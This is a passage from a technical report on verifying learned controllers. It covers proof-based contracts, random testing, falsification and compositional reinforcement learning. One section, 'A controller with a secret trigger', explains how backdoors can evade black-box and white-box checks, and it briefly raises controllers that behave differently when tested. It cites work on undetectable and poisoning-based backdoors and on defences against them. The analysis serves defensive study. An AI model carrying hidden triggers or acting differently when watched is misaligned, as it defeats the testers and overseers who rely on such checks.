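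For some systems, analysing a single step proves safety for unlimited time. In the lane example, every car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within 0.6 m after one step, so by induction it stays within 1 m forever. The set of positions within 1 m is an invariant, like those in the earlier proofs. For a realistic plant, finding an invariant is usually harder than checking one. α,β-CROWN can check a candidate by treating the controller, the plant and the proposed invariant as one large function and bounding its output.

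### Contracts for parts of the input space

A direct way to turn network proofs into a contract is to list the inputs for which the network's behaviour has been proved. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2018) report doing this for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each of which has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. They ran a network on 2,662,704 combinations of input values chosen by domain experts and verified the resulting advisories. A clustering algorithm then grouped nearby inputs with the same correct advisory. Each group defined a region with a centre and a radius, and the Reluplex solver checked whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in the region.

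The solver proved 177 regions safe in some sense. In 125 of them, the network never gives a wrong advisory. In the other 52, it never gives certain wrong advisories but might give others. This weaker result can still be useful if some mistakes are much more dangerous than others. One contract of the stronger kind has the form

|x − c|₁ ≤ 0.28 ⇒ advisory(x) = clear of conflict,

where c is the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) in normalised units and the distance is the sum of the differences in the five inputs.

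The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but they occupy a small part of the input space. If each normalised input has a range of length 1, this region fills 0.56⁵/120 of the space, or about 0.05%. Even 177 regions of this size with no overlap would fill only about 8%. The actual regions differ in size, so this is a rough estimate, but a union of such regions falls far short of a contract that covers all flights.

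The region is the contract's assumption, and during a conflict between two aircraft the inputs may leave that region within seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore propose run-time guards that switch to a fail-safe action when an input lies outside the proved regions. The system proof then also requires that the fail-safe action is safe and that the guard does not trigger so often that the aircraft becomes unusable.

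### Contracts for stages of a task

The regions in the ACAS Xu study came from clusters of inputs, and the system was not required to stay inside them. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, choose regions that lead into one another. Their example is a simulated F1/10 race car that must drive around a track without hitting the walls. It detects the walls with a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances in many directions.

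They divide tracks into five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each segment has a precondition, a small box of positions, headings and speeds in which the car may enter, and a postcondition for how it leaves. The proof has two parts:

1. From every state in the precondition, the car reaches the postcondition within a bounded time and without hitting a wall.
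2. The postcondition of every segment implies the precondition of every segment that could come next.

The second part allows a proof by induction. If the car enters the first segment correctly, it enters the second correctly, and so on for any number of segments in any order. The components here are stages in time, whereas the earlier contracts covered components that run at the same time.

The researchers trained one network for each of the two right turns, mirrored them for left turns, and used the 90-degree network on straights. Each network has two layers of 32 neurons. Another part of the controller predicts the segment type from the LiDAR readings and selects the network to use. Its predictions are sometimes wrong when a corner is still out of range, so the proof covers the combined controller, including these errors. Single networks trained on a whole track never completed a lap,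 even with up to 256 neurons per layer.

A program proposed the conditions based on simulated runs. The resulting precondition is narrow. The car must enter between 0.75 and 0.83 m from the left wall, heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, at 2.4 m/s. The researchers widened the ranges slightly for the final proof, but they still exclude a car that enters noticeably slower.

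They verified each segment with Verisig, which rewrites the network as a system of differential equations and analyses it together with the car. They cut each turn's precondition into 1,000 pieces to limit the growth of the enclosures. Each piece took 5.8 to 12.2 hours on average, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60. The four turns add up to about 36,500 hours of computation, which would take about 19 days on the researchers' 80-core machine if each piece used one core. Straights needed a separate induction because they can have any length, but its main step took only a few minutes.

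Most of this time came from a small uncertainty about where the controller switches. A real controller checks the segment type only every 0.1 seconds, so it may switch up to about 0.25 m late. When the researchers ignored this delay, each turn needed only 20 pieces and the total time fell to about 208 hours, less than a hundredth of the original.

Propagating ranges through the network took about 5% of the time for the 1,000-piece turns. The rest was spent analysing the environment, where the analysis has to branch whenever a laser ray could hit more than one wall. Faster network verifiers alone would therefore have helped little. A simpler model of the sensor might help more, provided it is still sound.

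### Contracts inside a theorem prover

A solver that can handle a large network may be unable to reason about differential equations, and a theorem prover has the opposite problem. The Vehicle language, introduced earlier with *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, lets the two share one specification ψ. With N for the network and Φ(f) for the statement that the system is safe with controller f, the solver proves ψ(N) and the theorem prover proves

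ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(f) for every function f.

A small example shows how much this can achieve. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit, the car moves sideways by its own velocity plus the wind, and the controller then changes the velocity. Its sensor reading s is within 0.25 of the true position p. If the last two readings are both within 3.25 of the centre, the specification requires the controller's output to be within 1.25 of

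−2s_new + s_old.

Write δ for the controller's deviation from this formula, ε for the sensor errors and Δw for the latest change in the wind. Substituting the formula into the equations of motion makes the old position, velocity and wind cancel, leaving

p_next = δ − 2ε_new + ε_old + Δw.

The absolute value of this is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3. The next reading is therefore within 3.25 of the centre, so the specification applies again at the next step. A car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air never gets more than 3 units from it. The solver only has to check a two-input network on one square of inputs, but the conclusion holds for unlimited time.

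The paper's main case study is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, C_safe. A dose takes time to reach its peak concentration, so the specification requires

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ C_safe.

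The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart that the effect of earlier ones is falling whenever a new one begins. The total after a new dose then cannot exceed the sum in the specification, and induction extends this to any number of doses. This step needs calculus, so the researchers proved it with about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq. The solver Marabou proved that a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons meets the specification. The researchers trained this network from the specification to show that a network can satisfy it.

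This is strong evidence that the two kinds of proof can be combined, but it is not a medical validation. The model treats the body as a single compartment, and a network that always outputs a dose of zero would also meet the specification. The Rocq proof holds for almost any absorption and elimination rates, but the solver checks the network only for particular values, so the network must be checked again for a patient with different rates. Rocq also accepts the solver's answer without checking it, so a bug in Vehicle or Marabou could invalidate the result. Solvers that produce checkable proofs could remove much of this risk.

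### Network size, inputs and horizon

Reports on these tools often give the size of the largest network, but this is little help in assessing controllers unless the range of inputs and the length of time are also known. The following table compares some of the examples.

| Example | Network | Inputs | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu in the contest of Ladner and colleagues | 13,000 parameters | 5 | One advisory |
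| VGG-16, an image classifier in the same contest | 138 million parameters | 150,528 | One classification, for inputs close to a given image |
| Race car of Ivanov and colleagues | Two layers of 32 neurons each | LiDAR readings | Any number of track segments |
| Vancomycin device | About 9,100 parameters | 5 | Any number of doses |

The first two rows describe problems that the contest set, and a verifier may fail on any of them. In the VGG-16 problems, the verifier must determine whether slightly changing some or all of a picture's pixels can change its label. A controller's contract has to hold over the whole operating range, which is usually a much larger set of inputs. The contest's problems on neural certificates for control systems, such as invariants represented by networks, use far smaller networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Its vision transformers have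 only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

Closed-loop reachability tools are also limited in how long a run they can check. The Vehicle paper reports that they rarely handle more than a few hundred steps, and at ten steps per second, 300 steps last half a minute. The longer guarantees in the table all rely on induction, and each required somebody to find conditions that the system restores after every segment or dose.

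*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of properties that verifiers can express as a further challenge. The contest's first specification format could not express properties that relate a network's outputs to its inputs through linear arithmetic, so some entrants added extra layers to their networks. A new version released in 2026 allows both these properties and nonlinear ones. Nonlinear properties matter for controllers because the safe braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Tool support is still incomplete.

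### Whether the method can extend to general AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of argument for much more general AI systems. The approach combines a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. In this report's terms, the world model is a stub for everything outside the AI system. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

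The obvious objection is that this kind of checking would not scale to general AI systems. The car that Ivanov and colleagues studied has four continuous state variables and two controls, and its proof took tens of thousands of hours. A general AI system might write software, operate a laboratory or negotiate with people. Nobody could list every state of its environment or every action available there, and its network would be far larger than any controller in the table.

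One reply is that the model can be much coarser than the world. The lane example ignores the engine and the tyres, but its proof is still valid if the equation x + u covers their effects. A coarse model could also be learned from data. In one of the contest's benchmarks, an aircraft steers along a taxiway using camera images. A generative network replaces the camera and produces images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two variables that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining this network to the controller gives a single network whose input is four numbers instead of a whole image, which is a small enough space for a verifier to search.

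This removes much of the computational difficulty, but the generator must be sound like any other stub. If it never produces glare from a low sun, the proof does not cover that case. Shen and Chou likewise state that their guarantees hold relative to the learned dynamics, and suggest adding error bounds calibrated on data. These bounds would make the model more conservative, but their reliability would depend on how well the data represents later use.

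The reply therefore seems convincing for machines with a few measurable outputs and well-understood physics. For a general AI system acting among people, a coarse model would have to allow for every relevant response to the system's actions. The proof would be unsound if the model allowed for too few responses, but almost no useful action would pass the check if it allowed for nearly everything. Faster verifiers would not solve this, and the examples above give little evidence that a suitable model exists.

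## Checking a controller through its inputs and outputs alone

A tester with black-box access can run a controller and record its commands, but cannot bound those commands over a whole range of inputs the way a network verifier can. Any general conclusion from the tests therefore depends on an assumption about the untested inputs. Each method below relies on a different assumption.

### Random runs without a failure

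In the simplest test, the tester connects the controller to a simulator, draws n independent runs at random and finds no failure. Let p be the probability that a run fails. If p exceeds some limit ε, the probability that all n runs succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ < (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The tester picks n so that the right-hand side is at most a small number δ, which requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the exact formula gives 4,603 runs. If all of them are clean, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that the controller fails in at most one run in 1,000. To claim at most one failure in a billion runs with the same confidence, the tester needs about 4.6 billion clean runs. At 100 seconds per run, the first test takes a little over five days of simulated driving and the second about 14,600 years.

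These numbers do not depend on the size of the network, which explains much of the method's appeal. The same 4,603 runs are enough for a controller with two neurons or one with billions of weights.

If sensor errors follow a bell curve, a hundred runs would usually miss the fault in the braking controller with the 28 m threshold, but only about one in 10,000 campaigns of 4,603 runs would miss it.

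The 99% describes the test procedure and is not the probability that a particular controller is safe. A controller whose failure rate is above 1 in 1,000 runs has at most a 1% chance of passing. If a team trains 100 controllers that all fail slightly more often than this, about one of them will pass, and a report on that one alone would be misleading. A team that retrains its controller on the failed runs has to draw new runs for the next test.

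The conclusion requires that the runs be independent and that the simulator draw them from the same distribution as real use. Consecutive steps of one run resemble each other, so a run with 1,000 steps counts as one sample.

### Random runs with some failures

If k of the n runs fail, the tester can use a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The upper limit p_U on the failure rate is the solution of

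Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. At a failure rate of p_U, a campaign would produce k or fewer failures with probability exactly δ, and at any higher rate it would be even less likely to. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p_U)ⁿ = δ, as before.

One failure in 4,603 runs raises the 99% limit from 0.0010 to about 0.0014. Five failures raise it to about 0.0028, although the observed rate is 0.0011. A tester who wants to claim 0.001 while allowing one failure needs about 6,640 runs and must fix that number of runs in advance. A tester who keeps adding runs until the limit looks acceptable will pass bad controllers more often than δ allows.

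### What conformal prediction adds

The bounds above use only whether each run passed. Conformal prediction uses a number from each run, such as the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle. Suppose the tester records this gap in 999 runs and the smallest value is 0.4 m. The next run, drawn in the same way, is no more likely than the others to have the smallest gap of all 1,000, so the probability that its gap is below 0.4 m is at most 1 in 1,000.

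More generally, take a score for which lower values are better, and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of n recorded scores. The score of a new run is then at most q with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new run with an earlier one would not change any probabilities. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence, but it fails if traffic changes or the team retrains the controller.

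Conformal prediction needs 999 runs here instead of 4,603 because its guarantee is weaker. Its probability of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the campaigns the tester might have drawn. The true probability can be higher in an unlucky campaign, whereas the 99% confidence guarantee limits such errors to 1% of campaigns.

The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers the method's use in offline verification, safe controller design and run-time monitoring. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a run in progress. A trained predictor forecasts the rest of the trajectory, and conformal prediction bounds the forecast error. The forecast and the error bound together give the probability that the run will violate its specification. The experiments used an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

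### Searching for the lowest score

Falsification also scores whole runs, but it chooses them deliberately. The score comes from a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on numerical signals over time. Each trace gets a robustness value ρ, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of ρ is the margin. The rules for computing it are short:

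- The condition x > c scores x − c at each moment.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

The aviation requirement from the start of the report, that two aircraft never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once, therefore scores

ρ = min over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100).

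Two aircraft that are 600 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically score 100 at that moment, because the horizontal distance alone keeps them safe.

A search program picks the disturbances, runs the controller with its stub, computes ρ and uses the result to pick the next disturbances. With the 28 m threshold, if the distance estimate is always e metres too high, a car at 20 m/s may have only 26 − e metres left when it starts to brake. It needs 25 m to stop, so the worst-case margin is 1 − e metres. Raising e from 0 to 0.5 shrinks the margin from 1 m to 0.5 m, so the search keeps raising e. Once e exceeds 1 m, the score is negative and the car crashes. A pass-or-fail result would be the same at 0 and 0.5 and would give the search no direction.

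A run with a negative score shows that the controller violates the specification, assuming only that the simulator is accurate for that run. If the search finds no such run, the tester can conclude nothing about the untested inputs without a further assumption.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses two cooperating programs to find runs in which an error in the learned component causes the whole system to violate its specification. A temporal-logic falsifier explores the behaviour of the whole system, and a separate analyser looks for errors in the learned component.

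This division can save work, as the braking example shows. Suppose a camera network estimates the distance to an obstacle, the car travels at 20 m/s and the controller brakes when the estimate is 29 m or less. If the obstacle is more than 27 m away, a wrong estimate at this step does no harm, because the car can still brake at the next one. If the obstacle is less than 25 m away and the car is not yet braking, it will crash whatever the estimate. The current estimate affects the outcome only when the obstacle is between 25 and 27 m away, so the analyser needs to search only for images from this range in which the network's estimate exceeds 29 m.

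The same idea works when the controller is the learned part. The falsifier tries the best and the worst possible command in each situation, then concentrates its search on situations where the two lead to different outcomes.

### A regulator that sees only traces

Robustness scores can also be used to grade randomly sampled runs. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a procedure modelled on certification. A regulator who never sees the learned policy's weights writes rules in STL, scores 100 of the policy's traces against each rule and sends the results to the designer. The designer changes the training reward and retrains the policy, and the regulator scores 100 new traces.

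The researchers tried this on a car in the video game Mario Kart and on a small wheeled robot, with three rules for each. One rule requires the car to return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it. After retraining, the share of traces that satisfied this rule rose from 8% to 99%. The share that obeyed the speed limit rose from 30% to 83%, and the average score of the speeding traces improved from −11.45 to −5.25. The paper reports an average rise of 43.8 percentage points over the six rules, but its percentages for the individual rules give an average of 39.5. The two differ because the paper lists a rise from 9% to 36% as 53 points instead of 27.

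The worst score on the track rule stayed at −19 after retraining. The average violation also scored −19, so every violation received the same score. The rule checks only whether the car is on the track, which means a car slightly off course scores the same as one far away. The severity of the remaining failure therefore cannot be compared with that of the earlier ones from the score alone. A rule about the distance to the edge of the track would give more informative scores and make violations easier to search for.

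The results are good evidence that feedback from traces can help a designer improve a policy, but they support only a weak safety claim. With one violation in 100 traces, the Clopper–Pearson bound puts the violation rate below about 6.5% with 99% confidence. The car also drove the same empty track under the same conditions every time, and the traces differed only because the policy chooses some of its actions at random. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address coverage or rare events.

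### Extending a few simulations to a whole set

An unsuccessful search would amount to a proof if the tester knew how quickly behaviour can change between one run and its neighbours. The DryVR tool, which Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, built for automotive systems, uses a bound of this kind. For any two runs in the same driving mode that start from states x₁ and x₂, the bound says that after t seconds

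distance between the runs ≤ |x₁ − x₂| · K · e^(γt),

where K and γ are constants. One simulation then covers a whole ball of starting states. Suppose K = 2 and γ = 0.1 per second, and the tester simulates a run from the centre of a ball with a radius of 0.1 m. After 10 seconds, every run that started in the ball is within 0.1 × 2 × e, or about 0.54 m, of the simulated one. If the simulated car stays at least 0.6 m from every unsafe position for those 10 seconds, all the other runs are safe too. If the margin is too small, the tool splits the ball into smaller ones and simulates each of them. Finitely many balls cover the whole set of starting states.

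DryVR has no equations from which to derive K and γ, so it estimates them from simulations. Taking logarithms turns the bound into a straight line:

ln(distance at time t / distance at the start) ≤ γt + ln K.

Every pair of simulated runs supplies points for the left-hand side, and a linear program finds a low line above all of them. Fan and colleagues argue that if (1/ε) ln(1/δ) points are drawn independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the line lies above all but a fraction ε of possible points. The same formula applies to random runs without a failure.

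Their derivation treats the line as if someone had chosen it before drawing the points, but fitting its two parameters to the sample requires somewhat more data. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a 2008 result by Campi and Garatti on randomly sampled optimisation problems raises the number of points required from about 4,600 to about 6,640. A larger difficulty is that the derivation assumes the points are independent. The tool typically learns from 10 to 20 traces. Even 20 traces form only 190 pairs, and the time points within each pair are closely related.

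The learned bounds nevertheless did well when the researchers checked them on 1,000 new traces for each driving mode. With more than 10 training traces, the bounds were correct at 96% of the points, and with more than 20, at over 99.9%. But the theorem that DryVR's verdicts are sound requires the bound to always hold. An error at one point in 1,000 could invalidate a verdict if it happens where two cars pass close to each other.

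In one test, a car overtakes another over a horizon of 50 time units. When the second car started about 15 units ahead, DryVR took 208 seconds to report that the manoeuvre was safe. When the second car started about 5 units ahead, DryVR found an unsafe run in 153 seconds.

DryVR treats the vehicle's motion as a black box and takes the logic that decides when to brake or change lanes as a readable graph. This report mainly considers the reverse case. To analyse an unreadable controller in the same way as DryVR, a tester would have to place it inside the black box and estimate a sensitivity bound for the whole closed loop.

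A controller that switches abruptly may have no such bound. Suppose two cars travelling at 20 m/s are 1 cm apart, and one measures a distance just above 29 m while the other measures just below. The second car brakes one step earlier, and the two stop about 2 m apart. The ratio of their final separation to their initial separation is 200, and it grows without limit as the initial separation shrinks, so no constant K is large enough. DryVR avoids this problem because its graph gives a time interval for each switch, and the analysis continues from every state the car could be in during that interval. A network that steers smoothly may well have a usable bound, but sampling its outputs cannot rule out a jump between samples.

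### Learning a finite model of the controller

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed another approach, called black-box checking, in 1999. It learns a finite model of the unreadable component and applies model checking to that model. The model is a Mealy machine, an automaton whose output depends on its current state and latest input. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) describes the procedure as a loop.

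1. Learn a Mealy machine from the component's responses, for example with the L* algorithm described earlier.
2. Check by model checking whether the machine satisfies the specification.
3. If it does not, run the violating input sequence on the real component. If the component also violates the specification, the fault is real. Otherwise the learned machine was wrong, and the sequence is used to correct it.
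4. If the machine satisfies the specification, test whether it behaves like the real component. Any difference leads back to the first step.

A violation found in the third step requires no further assumption, but a proof depends on the fourth step. Finite testing cannot show that two components always agree unless the tester knows a limit on the number of states.

For example, a controller might work correctly until it receives one particular series of 20 readings, each either high or low. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, series of that length. A tester who assumes that the controller has at most ten states will stop too early and accept a model without the fault.

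If the learned machine has n states and the component has at most m, the tester has to try every sequence of m − n + 1 inputs from every known state, followed by inputs that tell the states apart. With ten possible inputs and up to five undiscovered states, there are a million sequences to try from each state, and each further undiscovered state multiplies that number by ten. The 2020 paper uses an approximate comparison instead, so its version can find faults but cannot prove that there are none.

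A network without memory is a Mealy machine with one state, however many weights it has. The difficulty is then in choosing the inputs, because the method works only with a finite list of them. If the tester rounds the braking controller's distances to whole metres up to 100 and its speeds to whole metres per second up to 20, there are 2,121 inputs, which are easy to test one by one, but the result holds only for those rounded values. If the tester also allows for two hidden states of memory, the number of input series rises to about 9.5 billion.

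The original method is for deterministic systems. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) mentions a related technique for systems that respond partly at random, as many learned policies do.

Recent work on learned policies often builds the model from recorded runs. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) groups similar states into the nodes of a graph and estimates the probability of each transition from the recordings. A separately trained estimator predicts the future safety cost from each node, and nodes above a threshold count as unsafe. The model checker Storm then checks whether the policy has at least a required probability of reaching its goal without passing through an unsafe node. The researchers tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on insulin dosing.

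If Storm reports a violation, they conclude that the policy is certainly unsafe, which seems too strong. A path through the graph can join the start of one recorded run to the end of another, so it may not match any real run. The labels are also estimates. Replaying the path on the real policy, as in black-box checking, would show whether the violation is real.

The recordings may lack important transitions, so Le and colleagues do not conclude that the policy is safe when Storm reports no violation. They then search from the riskiest states and steer the search towards situations that the recordings rarely cover. They also derive a probabilistic guarantee that the combined procedure detects violations. For this guarantee, they assume that the graph covers every state the policy can reach. A finite set of recordings cannot establish this assumption, which is another form of the soundness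 condition for stubs.

### A controller with a secret trigger

All four approaches fail for a controller that someone has built to misbehave on a secret input. Suppose the braking controller works correctly for every pair of 32-bit readings except one. There are 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible pairs, so a trillion uniformly random tests would have about a 5 in 100 million chance of finding the secret pair.

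After a trillion clean tests, the tester could correctly claim that the failure rate for random readings is tiny. The claim is useless once an attacker who knows the secret can influence the sensor, because the inputs no longer come from the tested distribution. If the controller behaves normally right up to the trigger, the score used in a falsification search doesn't guide the search toward it. A sensitivity bound learned from ordinary runs is wrong at the trigger, and a learned model omits the trigger unless the tester's inputs happen to include it.

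The trigger need not look unusual. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) studies learned policies whose triggers lie within the normal range of observations but require a combination of conditions that almost never occurs naturally. A controller that can distinguish a test from real operation would raise a similar problem, even without a secret number.

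A better test than random sampling would not solve this in general. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change the classifier's output by slightly changing its input. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm that can only query the classifier will find an input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. The theorem applies to any controller that chooses from a fixed list of commands, such as the five advisories of ACAS Xu.

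The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly invert. Nobody has proved this, but practically all of modern cryptography relies on it, so a tester should not count on the assumption being false.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some simple networks with randomly drawn first-layer weights, a backdoor can remain undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The result also limits the white-box methods of the previous section. An efficient verifier that never certifies a backdoored network as robust must also reject almost all honest networks of the same type, since otherwise its verdicts could be used to detect the backdoor. Practical verifiers can still succeed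 on particular small networks, partly because they may take exponential time.

### What later work has answered

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks with a restricted design, including a fixed random first layer. Honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. The backdoor makes pairs of very different inputs produce almost identical outputs, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find these pairs efficiently.

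In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an attacker whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Defending against this attacker is exactly as hard as learning the function if computing time is unlimited. When computing time is limited, defence is easier than learning for some classes of functions but impossible for classes rich enough to hide how a program works.

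Other results help the defender. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, using only black-box access. Suppose the correct command u is a linear function of the readings x. Then

u(x) = u(x − r) + u(r)

for any r. The defender picks r at random, queries the controller at x − r and at r, and adds the two commands. Even if x is the trigger, the controller almost certainly never receives it. The published methods choose the queries more carefully, so that each one looks like an ordinary random input, and combine many of them.

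This requires the correct behaviour to have a simple form, such as a function close to linear or polynomial. The crosswind example in the previous section qualifies, because the specification keeps the network's output within 1.25 of a linear formula. But the answer to each of the two queries may be off by 1.25, so their sum may be off by 2.5, and the network would have to meet a stricter limit. Nobody has shown that a suitable form exists for a controller with complicated behaviour, such as an aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

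Backdoors that enter only through the labels of contaminated training data are easier to reconstruct. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples has learned that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate copy. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective backdoor could be recovered. However, the defender needs the model's weights and examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and a black-box tester who has never seen the trigger has neither. The result also does not cover a malicious trainer who writes the rule directly into the weights.

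Some defences look for signs of a backdoor in a learned policy's behaviour. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports that backdoored policies tend to choose actions with slightly different probabilities from clean policies, even when no trigger is present. *PolicyGuard* (2026) models normal behaviour and flags suspicious time steps during operation, without access to the policy's parameters. Both worked well against known attacks. However, an efficient black-box test cannot find any such difference in policies with the cryptographic backdoors of 2022, and *BehaviorGuard* leaves attackers who deliberately avoid detection to future work.

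A developer is unlikely to create a cryptographic trigger by accident, and ordinary faults, such as the late braking at 28 m, usually affect many similar inputs. Random tests and searches are therefore still worthwhile for controllers from a trusted source. For a controller from an untrusted supplier, black-box tests cannot replace evidence about who trained it and how.

The following table lists the premise behind each conclusion.

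| Method | Extra premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| n random runs, none fails | Runs are independent and drawn as in real use | The failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ |
| n random runs, k fail (Clopper–Pearson) | The same, with n fixed in advance | The failure rate is at most p_U, with confidence 1 − δ |
| Conformal prediction | The new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones | The new score is at most q with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over campaigns |
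| Falsification, violation found | The simulator is accurate for that run | The system violates the specification |
| Falsification, no violation found | None that the search itself supplies | None about untested runs |
| Sensitivity bounds (DryVR) | The learned bound holds for every pair of runs | Every run from the starting set is safe up to the time limit |
| Black-box checking | The component is deterministic, with at most m states and a finite list of inputs | The specification holds for every sequence of those inputs |
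| Policy graph of Le and colleagues, followed by a search | The graph covers every state that the policy can reach | The procedure probably detects any violations |

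## Combining component results into a claim about the system

Testing one controller produces a result such as "it succeeds in at least 98% of runs, with 99% confidence". The proof rules for contracts combine statements that hold in every run, so combining percentages requires additional reasoning. That reasoning depends on whether the components take turns or run at the same time.

### Controllers that run one after another

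Suppose a robot has to cross two rooms and has a separate learned controller for each. The first controller succeeds with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.97. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which we can multiply the two and conclude that the robot crosses both rooms with probability 0.9506. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework to controllers that observe only part of their surroundings, and includes a full proof.

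Each controller comes with four items:

- entry conditions, the set of states in which it may take over;
- exit conditions, the set of states it has to reach;
- a time limit;
- a required success probability p.

The controller meets its specification if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p. For any two controllers, the exit set of one must either lie entirely inside the entry set of the other or not overlap with it at all. The same next controllers are then available whichever exit state the robot reaches.

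A small decision model can now replace the environment. Its states are the handover points, plus a goal state and a failure state. Choosing a controller leads to its handover point with probability p and to the failure state otherwise. Standard planning algorithms find the sequence of controllers most likely to reach the goal in this model. If every controller meets its specification, the real robot provably reaches the goal at least as often as the model predicts.

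The proof is by induction over the handovers. The robot reaches the first handover with probability at least 0.98. Any state in which it arrives is an entry state of the second controller, which succeeds from there with probability at least 0.97. The probability that both controllers succeed is therefore at least 0.98 × 0.97, even if they tend to fail for related reasons. The bound holds because a "state" includes everything that affects the future. If a wet floor makes both rooms slippery, the wet floor is part of the state, and the second controller must succeed with probability at least 0.97 on wet floors too.

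The same model can also set the requirements. Given a target success probability for the whole task, an optimisation program searches for the required probabilities with the lowest total for which some plan still meets the target. For two controllers run in sequence and a target of 0.95, each would need a success probability of √0.95, or about 0.975. After each round of training, the program replaces its estimates with measured success rates. Once a controller has used up its training budget, the program treats its measured rate as fixed. If no plan can meet the target, the engineer has to lower it, allow more training or divide the task differently.

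### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tried this on a simulated labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava that ends the run on contact. The target was to reach the exit with probability 0.95. Each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. The controllers were networks with two layers of 64 neurons, and the researchers estimated each one's success rate from 300 runs that began in random entry states.

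The shortest route needed four controllers and led through the lava. The program required a success rate of about 97% from the controller for the upper lava room, but that controller reached only 88% after the maximum 500,000 training steps. The program then switched to a longer route that avoided the lava. This route needed five controllers with a success rate of 99% each, which multiply to about 95.1% (0.99⁵). All five met the requirement, and the measured success rate of the assembled system closely matched the model's prediction.

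In a second version, the controllers received only camera images of their immediate surroundings. The lava controller reached 94%, for a predicted 91% over the whole route, and the program switched routes again. In a third version, the controllers rolled a ball through the labyrinth in a physics simulator and met the target after 450,000 training steps. A single network trained on the whole task had not met it after 13 million steps. In the first version, the corresponding figures were under 2 million steps for the separate controllers and about 30 million for the single network. Neary and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair because the single network was not told the handover points.

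In the last experiment, the researchers tested controller reuse in four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. The first required three controllers and 150,000 training steps. The second reused two of these controllers and required one new one. By the fourth, every controller on the chosen route already existed, so the model could predict, before the system had taken a step there, that the system would meet its target.

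### What sampled tests establish about every entry state

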